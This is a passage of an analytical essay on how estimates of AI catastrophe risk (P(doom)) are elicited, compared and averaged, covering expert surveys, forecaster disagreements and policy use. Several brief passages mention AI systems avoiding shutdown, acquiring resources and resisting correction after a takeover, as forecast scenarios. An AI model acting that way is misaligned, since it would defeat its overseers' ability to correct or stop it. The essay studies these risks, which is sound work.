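| AI that can do every task has an "extremely bad" effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

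The question about losing control describes a narrower event than the question about AI advances in general, because AI could also cause extinction while people control it, for example if a government used it to design a weapon. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, yet respondents gave it higher estimates.

Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times what random assignment alone would typically produce, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 survey. Perhaps the words "inability to control" made the outcome easier to imagine by giving respondents a concrete story.

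The doubling of the median overstates this effect, since the mean rose by only about a fifth. Many respondents answered exactly 5%, and AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile was also 5%. When answers cluster at round numbers, a small shift can move the median from one cluster to the next. Here, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, which moved the median from 5% to 10%.

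The question with a limit of 100 years produced a slightly lower mean than the one without a limit, as it should. The mean for an "extremely bad" effect was only 9%, which is more puzzling. That category includes extinction, and the question told respondents to assume that AI able to do every task will exist, which should make extinction from AI more likely. Respondents may have given less probability to the worst outcome because they also had to assign some to four others. If so, the answer format affected the estimates here too, though by less than a factor of two.

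AI Impacts defends the survey by pointing out that the medians of all four questions are 5% or 10%. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the finding that a typical researcher gives at least 5% does not depend on the wording of any one question. AI Impacts also found a median of 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a special interest in AI risk did not produce the headline result.

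This is good evidence that neither the wording nor a committed minority inflated the answers. It does not address the objection about percentages, because respondents answered all four questions in per cent. The cluster at 5% would be expected if many researchers use "5%" to mean "small". However, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least 10%, which is harder to read as "almost impossible". The survey's other test of format also had a modest effect: asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the time until machines could do every task. But that test concerned dates, and people may be less consistent about very small probabilities.

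### A forecast of votes that became a probability

Even when everyone answers the same question, their answers may be reported as answers to a different one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In 2025 it reported the results as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress.

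An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate but expect the panel to disagree, with 28% choosing slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid. This expert would answer 23% for rapid progress while believing that it has no chance of happening. The same answer from an expert who expects every panel member to recognise the right scenario would mean a 23% chance of rapid progress.

When a scenario is unlikely, its expected share of the votes will often be higher than its probability. If someone gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks 80% of the panel would choose it if it happened and 10% would if it did not, their answer to the panel's question should be 17%.

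The institute asked experts to forecast the panel's votes because anyone will be able to count those votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, even if people still argue about which scenario came true. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction fixed the description but could not change the answers already given. The question and its scenarios filled about three and a half pages, and at least one panel member later said they had answered it as an ordinary probability. The 23% is therefore an average of answers to two different questions, and it is unknown how many panel members answered each. The problem affects one of the report's 18 questions, but it is the one people are most likely to quote.

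Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios in their survey of economic forecasts, but they did ask for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. In the slow scenario, AI can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student by 2030, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. If AI made much less progress than that, the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three, so a respondent could give it a high probability without expecting even these abilities by 2030.

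### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied what people disagree about when they share a definition, an answer format and a date. For the study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The worried participants were all subject experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other effective altruists had recommended them.

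For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued with one another online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They all used the institute's definition of existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and a collapse lasting a million years.

The table gives the median answers. Those for the death of over 60% of people come from Rosenberg's later online reply about the study.

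| Event caused by AI | Sceptics | Worried participants | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first answers | 0.10% | 25% | 250 | 2.4 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final answers | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 2.2 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years | 1% | 32% | 32 | 1.5 |
| At least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 0.1 |

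After two months of argument, the groups' estimates still differed by a factor of 167. They had moved slightly closer, partly for reasons other than persuasion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

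The ratio falls from 167 to 32 when the question is about the broader event of 60% of people dying. On a log scale, about two thirds of the gap remains. Most of the change comes from the sceptics, which fits the earlier argument that some people would always survive somewhere.

The near-agreement of 30% and 40% came from a question that changed both the period and the outcome. It covered 1,000 years instead of about 77. It also counted a halving of the population and a fall in people's average rating of their own well-being to below 4 out of 10, if AI caused them. A sceptic who thinks AI might make people miserable in 2800 and a worried expert who thinks it might cause extinction in 2050 could both answer 40%. Nobody can tell how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the milder harms.

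The groups agree more closely on the wider set of harms over 1,000 years than on existential catastrophe by 2100, even after accounting for the larger probabilities. Larger probabilities leave less room for large ratios, since no estimate can be more than 3.3 times 30%. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, have no upper limit. Measured in odds, the groups differ by a factor of about 208 on existential catastrophe and 1.6 on the wider set of harms.

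The two groups therefore seem to differ more about when AI might do severe damage than about whether it ever will. The worried participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the 1,000 years. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median worried participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

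However, the two groups largely agree about the arrival of powerful AI. The sceptics' median probability that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the worried participants' was 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe given its arrival is about 0.13% (0.12% divided by 0.90), and the worried participants' is about 23% (20% divided by 0.88). The ratio is then 170, essentially the same as before.

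The dispute is about what happens after that. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main differences in what the groups expect:

- how long AI will take to go from this level to abilities far beyond people's in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

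Some sceptics added that physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

### Would new evidence bring the groups together?

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the gap between their estimates was 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow it by about 5%, to 21.5 points.

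The expected reduction is an average over both possible answers, so one answer could change minds more than the average suggests. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and would worry more if METR found some. The worried participants would worry less if years passed without such demonstrations.

The crux is itself ambiguous. "Avoid being shut down" could mean that an AI pays several cloud companies to run copies of it, so deleting one copy achieves little. It could also mean that the AI breaks into secured private computing clusters, which is much harder. If METR found the first ability but not the second, the two groups might disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

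Questions about AI's economic effects over the next few years were not strong cruxes, and neither were many questions about progress in AI's abilities. A surprising rise in productivity, for example, would apparently do little to settle the argument about catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap to more general beliefs. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried participants started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, which suggests that social circles also shape these estimates.

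Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 AI experts. Their views formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other treating it as an agent they cannot. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The experts least familiar with such safety concepts were also the least worried.

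Learning about these arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. The 2023 collaboration suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments does not fully explain the disagreement. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and learned to summarise the other side's case, and their final estimate of the risk was 0.12%.

The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the factor of 167 does not measure disagreement among experts in general. The 2022 tournament's eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters is more representative, but imprecise. With so few AI experts, the 95% confidence interval for their median of 3% runs from 0.49% to 10%, as Grace and colleagues report. The interval for the superforecasters' 0.38% runs from 0.10% to 0.75%, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than eight.

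### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues' scenarios make it possible to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast growth first without any assumption about AI and then under slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and they gave each scenario a probability. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate 47.4% and the rapid 14.0%.

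Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance (a measure of spread) of the economists' forecasts into four parts.

| Source of the variance | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
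| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. A typical economist who forecasts 3.3% growth by 2030 in the rapid scenario also thinks growth could be as low as 1.2% or as high as 5.5%. Two such economists could publish different central forecasts and still find each other's plausible.

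Most of the disagreement is about economic effects. For growth in 2030, they account for 16.1 of the 16.4 points that reflect disagreement, or 98%. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern for unemployment, household income and wealth inequality.

The share for AI progress is tiny largely because economists expect growth to differ little between the scenarios. Their median forecast for growth in 2030 is 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. An economist at the 25th percentile gives rapid progress a 6.7% chance, and one at the 75th percentile gives it 20%. Moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only about 0.13 percentage points. Within a single scenario, the middle half of the economists' forecasts covers a range 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points wide.

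If everyone instead believed that rapid progress leads to 30% growth, as in GATE, the same difference in probability would change expected growth by about 3.7 points, and disagreement about AI progress would matter a great deal. Cunningham's conclusion could therefore be right for published forecasts, some of which assume full automation, even though it is wrong for the economists in this survey.

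The survey's design may also have hidden some disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may picture AI that barely qualifies and another may picture AI far beyond it. If they then forecast different growth rates, the calculation counts the difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is limited, because the respondents' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. Most respondents who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

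The researchers also capped growth in the pooled forecasts at 10% to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, although some AI experts expected much more. The cap removes much of the dispute about explosive growth. The researchers also had to leave out 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the forecasts for the separate scenarios were inconsistent with the overall forecast.

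The survey's layout could also have influenced the answers. Respondents saw past growth rates prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have kept forecasts close to historical experience. The examples about lightning and newborn presidents may have influenced the college graduates in a similar way.

The groups' median answers are close when everyone forecasts the same quantity for the same scenario and date. For growth around 2050 after rapid AI progress, the medians are 3.5% for economists, 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI experts, so the highest is 1.5 times the lowest. Subtracting the long-run baseline of 1.7% leaves 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points of added growth, a factor of two. Published forecasts of total growth differ by a factor of about 14, though that compares the highest and lowest forecasts in a list rather than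 group medians.

Changing people's expectations about AI may not bring their economic forecasts much closer together. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than this survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

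### Format, wording and belief on one scale

Logarithms put the effects in these studies on a common scale, although the people and the questions differ.

| Comparison | What differs | Ratio of medians | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates, extinction from AI by 2100 | Answer format and examples | 600,000 | 5.8 |
| AI researchers, extinction or disempowerment | Wording | 2 | 0.3 |
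| Sceptics, existential catastrophe or over 60% of people dying | Event | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Worried participants, the same two events | Event | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Tournament, extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts or superforecasters | 8 | 0.9 |
| 2023 collaboration, existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics or worried participants | 167 | 2.2 |
| Growth around 2050 after rapid AI progress | Economists or AI experts | 1.5 | 0.2 |

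Differences in belief account for a large part of the spread in estimates of catastrophe risk. Participants in the 2023 collaboration used the same definition, date and format, but their estimates still differed by about 2.2 orders of magnitude. Using the broader event would reduce that gap by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude. For growth, the groups' medians differ little, and most of the variance in economists' forecasts is uncertainty that each economist would acknowledge.

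The answer format had the largest effect, but only the college graduates took that test, so we can't assume that it would lower experts' estimates by the same factor of 600,000. If the 1-in-X format lowered everyone's estimates by the same factor, the sceptics' and the worried participants' estimates would still be 167 times apart, and only the level of risk would be in doubt. If it lowered the sceptics' 0.12% much more than the worried participants' 20%, the gap would be wider than the study found.

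## Can estimates of AI catastrophe be compared or averaged?

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 1%, and another puts the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI at 20%. If a newspaper reported that experts see an average risk of 10.5%, it would be averaging estimates of two different outcomes, with only one forecaster's estimate for each.

The problem arises even when one person gives all the estimates. Christiano's five probabilities from 2023, which range from 11% for mass death in a takeover to 46% for a ruined future, average 22.8%. Dropping the 46% lowers the average to 17%, even though his views haven't changed. The 22.8% is the chance of winning a bet on one of the five events picked at random, and no government faces that bet. An average of published P(doom) figures can likewise rise from one year to the next just because interviewers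 asked more people about milder outcomes.

### Conversions that follow from the rules of probability

If one event includes another, the wider event is at least as likely. Suppose "loss of control" covers every extinction that AI causes. A forecaster who gives 1% for extinction must then give at least 1% for loss of control, and another who gives 20% for loss of control can give at most 20% for extinction. These limits are so loose that the two might agree completely, both giving 1% for extinction and 20% for loss of control.

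The limits are more informative when the narrower event has the higher estimate. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Anyone who accepts this must also put the chance that over a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at 10% or more, since almost any extinction would involve deaths on that scale. The superforecasters' median for this wider event was 0.73%. The two estimates therefore imply chances of catastrophe by 2050 that differ by a factor of roughly 14 or more, regardless of how likely each side thinks it is that a catastrophe would leave survivors.

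Anyone using such limits must first check that the wider event includes the narrower one. Many definitions of takeover, for example, leave out extinctions that people cause with AI's help.

For conditional forecasts, multiplying by the chance of the condition gives only part of the overall risk. The full rule is:

overall risk = risk if the condition holds × chance that it holds + risk if it fails × chance that it fails

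If someone thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving this century, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it does and 1% from weaker AI if it doesn't, their overall risk is 14.3%, with 14 percentage points from AGI and 0.3 from weaker AI. People often leave out the risk from weaker AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) count only the risk that AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people and then takes over. They acknowledge that their total is too low because it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

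Their formula for doom multiplies the chances of several steps:

p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄]

Here *p*₁ is the chance that such AI arrives and *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over. Given a takeover, *p*₃ is the chance that the AI's goals conflict with human well-being from the start. If they don't, *p*₄ is the chance that they go wrong later and the AI resists correction.

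Growiec and Prettner use made-up inputs to show how people could arrive at well-known estimates. Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a total risk of 19%. Assuming that the AI will certainly arrive, and setting *p*₂ and *p*₃ to 30% and *p*₄ to 50%, gives 20%. Two people with these similar totals would still disagree about the risk once the AI exists, which is 37.5% with the first set of inputs and 20% with the second.

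Some differences between questions have no such rule. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* compares Carlsmith's 5% for existential catastrophe with the 15% central estimate of the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The Future Fund's figure is conditional on AGI arriving, but Carlsmith's is not. Dividing his 5% by his 65% chance that such AI becomes possible gives 7.7%, which reduces the gap from threefold to about twofold.

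The other two differences work in opposite directions. Carlsmith counted only catastrophes before 2070, so removing that cutoff would raise his figure. According to Bates, Carlsmith's model also includes catastrophes from deliberate misuse of AI, so excluding those would lower it. Only Carlsmith could say how much each change would move his figure. Spreading the risk evenly over the years is not a reliable way to adjust for the date, because for the superforecasters it gave a 2030 figure about 390 times too high.

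### From a twentyfold gap to a fourfold one

Of the two forecasters from the beginning, the first gave 1% for extinction and the second gave 20% for loss of control. Suppose both think that a fifth of loss-of-control cases end in extinction, which is close to Greenblatt's view. The first forecaster's estimate then implies 5% for loss of control, and the second's implies 4% for extinction. Their estimates for each event differ by a factor of four, not 20. The averages are 12.5% for loss of control and 2.5% for extinction, so the newspaper's 10.5% was wrong for both.

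The result depends heavily on the assumed fifth.

| Share of loss-of-control cases that end in extinction | First forecaster's implied chance of loss of control | Second forecaster's stated chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 20% | 20-fold |
| Half | 2% | 20% | 10-fold |
| A fifth | 5% | 20% | 4-fold |
| A twentieth | 20% | 20% | None |
| A fiftieth | 50% | 20% | 2.5-fold, with the first forecaster higher |

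The share is a belief about how AI would treat people, so the conversion is only as accurate as that belief, and the forecasters may disagree about it. If the first thinks every loss of control ends in extinction and the second thinks a fifth do, their estimates differ 20-fold for loss of control (1% and 20%) but fourfold for extinction (1% and 4%). Asking each person about both events avoids the conversion, as the 2022 tournament did for extinction and catastrophe.

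### Mean, median or geometric mean?

Averaging estimates makes sense only if they all refer to the same event, period and conditions. The 2023 study of sceptics and worried participants meets this requirement. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%, which gives a mean of about 10%.

The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.7%, far below the arithmetic mean of 10%. The odds are 0.0012 for the sceptics (0.12% divided by 99.88%) and 0.25 for the worried participants (20% divided by 80%). Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of 0.0173. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead, the geometric mean would fall to 0.17%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 10%.

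The median of two numbers is their mean. In larger groups, extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it can jump when opinion is split. If 11 people say 0.12% and 11 say 20%, the median is about 10%. Adding one more person to either side would move it to that side's answer.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends taking the mean of experts' probabilities. If one expert is right and nobody can tell which, the mean is the probability to use. It also keeps related probabilities consistent. Suppose the only possible outcomes are extinction, survival under AI rule and continued human control, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The mean gives each outcome a third, while the geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, which adds up to about 97% instead of 100%.

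A commenter on the essay suggests rescaling the three results so that they add up to 100%. The essay's author replies that the pooled chance of extinction would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the other two outcomes.

The mean's main weakness is that one extreme estimate can dominate it, as another commenter's example shows. If nine people correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. Likewise, if one of ten forecasters is certain of AI catastrophe, the mean is at least 10%.

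The geometric mean has a property called external Bayesianity. If everyone agrees on how strongly new evidence should change the odds, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose both the sceptics and the worried participants see evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean is 3.4% in either order, but the arithmetic mean is 16.8% if the groups update first and 18.3% if they pool first.

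In a 2014 study of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, Satopää and colleagues found that the geometric mean of odds predicted outcomes more accurately than the mean or the median. Commenters on the essay report that the geometric mean and the median were both more accurate than the mean on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

No rule for combining estimates can always be right if it uses only the estimates themselves. In one of the essay's examples, two experts start from the same probability, collect independent evidence and both end up at 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence against the event, and combining their evidence gives 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence for it, and combining their evidence gives 50%.

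The choice of averaging rule can greatly change the combined estimate. Among participants in the 2022 tournament who gave a nonzero risk of extinction from AI, the mean risk is 0.12% a year, which is 22 times the 0.0055% a year given by the geometric mean of odds.

Bates's survey shows how much can depend on this choice. Bates asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step towards catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the picks. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. The Future Fund had said that an estimate of 3% would lead it to make a major change of direction, so whether the answers call for such a change depends on the averaging method.

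Bates attributes the low figure to uncertainty about the steps, because one very low answer in a chain pulls the product down. But uncertainty alone does not lower the mean. If the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from using a geometric mean. Picking each step's answer from a different person also removes any correlation between one person's answers, and someone pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the rest. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%.

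For the sceptics and the worried participants, the mean seems the better choice. They spent eight weeks sharing evidence, so their estimates differ mostly because they have different views of the world. The mean is 10% for a reader who thinks each group is equally likely to be right, and 2.1% for one who gives the sceptics a 90% chance of being right. Because the result depends so much on whom the reader trusts, publishing the two medians side by side is more informative than publishing any pooled figure.

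### What to do with a zero

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, even if everyone else says 99%. If someone else answers 100%, the mean is undefined. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament, six of them superforecasters, did answer 0% for extinction from AI.

Leaving out estimates of 0% removes the least worried people and biases the result upwards. Replacing the zeros with a small number makes the result depend on which number the analyst chooses. If one person says 0% and another says 20%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled estimate of 4.8%, while 0.01% gives 0.5% and one in a million gives 0.05%.

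Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% but kept all other answers. A respondent who wrote 0.1% therefore counted as less worried than one who wrote 0%. Bates calls this "slightly inelegant" and assumes that people who wrote 0% meant "almost certainly not". That assumption is probably right, but "almost certainly not" could mean a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

The mean and the median can both be calculated when some answers are zero, which is a practical reason to prefer them in surveys of the public. Whichever method researchers use, they should report how many people answered zero and how they treated those answers.

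### Should governments use these numbers?

People who use P(doom) in decisions can argue that every AI policy implies a probability, even if no one states it. For example, a government that spends nothing on prevention acts as if the risk were close to zero. Stating the probability at least lets others challenge it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not rely on estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar past events and no tested theory, so their numbers are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people an explanation when it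 restricts what they may do with AI, and that a guess does not provide one.

A good track record would not show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overestimates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. For the same reason, results from geopolitical questions cannot show which rule for pooling forecasts works best for risks far below 1%.

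Averaging does not remove a bias that most forecasters share, and even growing agreement could be misleading. The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, and its medians are now public. If the tournament were repeated, participants could copy those medians, and their estimates could move closer together without any new evidence.

Policymakers may also interpret the numbers in unexpected ways. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for people whose estimates were about a thousand times lower.

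A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that uncertainty about the risk also applies to their own claims. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thinks policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. This is a strong argument against banning open models but a weaker one against funding safety research, which restricts nobody.

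Another reader points out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. Scientists can calculate the danger from an asteroid if nobody does anything. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A forecaster might give a P(doom) of 2% only because they expect strict regulation, in which case the 2% is not an argument against regulating. Surveys could instead ask for the risk with and without a particular law. The answers would still be guesses, but policymakers could use them to estimate the law's effect.

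### Reporting evidence instead of probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes keeping the question of how probable a catastrophe is and adding two more: how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you are certain of a star on only one of the six sides, so your Belief is 1/6. The three unseen sides might all have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between the two measures what you don't know.

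Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% can mean very different things. One may have full knowledge and think catastrophe happens in a quarter of cases, so their Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The other may have almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, which leaves 0.3% as evidence against catastrophe. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence, so it also gives this expert a probability of 25% (0.1 divided by 0.4).

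Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the worried participants could share a 0.05% Belief in catastrophe, even though their first estimates differed 250-fold. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked them about this, so it is only a possibility, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest different Beliefs.

Combining experts' estimates is no easier in this system. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are undecided about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If they are instead certain that the remaining cases are safe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn concedes that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts would still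 be putting numbers on something unknowable.

A minister who hears that the figure lies between 0.1% and 99.7% still has to decide what to do. Lohn's best reply is that such a wide range is useful because it shows that research could change the answer, which a single estimate of 25% would not show. Asking the extra questions would also elicit some of the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor want. But it would not settle what counts as a catastrophe, which Lohn explicitly sets aside, so experts would still have to agree on a definition first.

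### When 1% and 25% call for the same action

The exact probability may matter less than the dispute suggests. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk a hypothetical planner acting for humanity would accept in return for fast economic growth under AI. In their simplest case, the AI has taken over and either kills everyone immediately or makes the economy grow much faster. The planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year.

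How much extinction risk growth can justify depends on risk aversion, which here describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a value of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. Above 1, well-being has an upper limit, so no amount of growth can make up for more than a small risk of extinction.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk if the economy grows by 10% a year | Highest acceptable risk if it grows by 30% a year |
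|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0009% | 0.001% |

Risks of 1% and 25% lead to different decisions in only one of these six cases, where risk aversion is 1 and growth is 10%. With 30% growth at the same risk aversion, the planner would go ahead at either risk. With higher risk aversion, the planner would refuse at either. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, based on studies of how individuals behave, but warn that nobody knows whether these values apply to the survival of humanity. (Their text gives 0.0028% where their table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

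People with very different estimates can support the same policy, but not always. If the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried participants' 20% were their estimates for this event, the planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would go ahead at 0.12% and refuse at 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about whether the true risk is 1% or 0.01%, and that difference matters because it too could change the decision.

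In a discussion of *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one side holds that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter replies that the chance for any one decade should start far below 1% and rise only with evidence.

The size of the risk also affects how much is worth spending to reduce it. In a world of eight billion people, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk saves eight million lives on average if the risk is 1%, and 200 million if it is 25%. Either number would justify a large research budget. A measure as costly as halting AI development for decades might be worthwhile only at 25%.

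### What to publish with an estimate

Many of these problems would be smaller if each estimate came with a few details. The table lists these details and gives them for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

| Detail | Superforecasters' estimate from 2022 |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left |
| Causes | AI only |
| Time horizon | By 2100 |
| Conditions | None |
| Baseline | 1% for extinction from any cause |
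| Answer format | Percentages |
| Pooling rule | Median of 88 answers |
| Results under other definitions | 2.13% for the death of over 10% of people; 1% for extinction from any cause if AGI arrives by 2070 |

The baseline should also include the safety efforts the forecaster expects, since Christiano's 15% estimate for a takeover would have been about 50% without any such efforts.

The information in the last row is what P(doom) lists most often lack, and economists do better at providing it. Mouchel and colleagues report their count of exposed workers for five different weights on tasks that need extra software. Aghion and Bunel show how their growth forecast changes when every input is at its lowest or highest plausible value. Growiec and Prettner give acceptable risks for four levels of risk aversion, five growth rates and four discount rates. A reader who disagrees with one of these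 assumptions can look up the result for another.

### How energy researchers narrowed their estimates

Researchers who study power plant emissions once had a similar problem. A life-cycle assessment adds up the greenhouse gases from building, running and dismantling a plant and divides them by the electricity it produces. Hundreds of these assessments gave widely varying results, and differences in method made them hard to compare, according to *Life Cycle Assessment Harmonization* by NLR, the US energy laboratory formerly known as NREL. NLR recalculated many of them with common assumptions.

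*Wind Energy Results* reports that published estimates for wind power ranged from 1.7 to 81 grams of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour. After harmonisation they ranged from 3.0 to 45, a range 47% narrower. The range of the middle half of the estimates shrank by only 14%, so most of the narrowing was at the extremes. The central estimate fell by about 10%.

The most important adjustment was to the capacity factor, the share of a turbine's maximum output that it actually produces. Most of a turbine's emissions come from building it, so for the same turbine, a study that assumes a capacity factor of 20% will report about twice as many emissions per kilowatt-hour as one that assumes 40%.

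The effect of harmonisation on other technologies varied. CleanTechnica's *NREL Publishes Cradle-to-Grave Assessment of Greenhouse Gases from Energy Sources* reports that harmonisation narrowed ranges by up to 90%. CleanTechies' *Renewables They Are Who We Thought They Were* reports that harmonisation greatly reduced the variation for concentrated solar power, but that estimates for fossil fuels still differed enormously.

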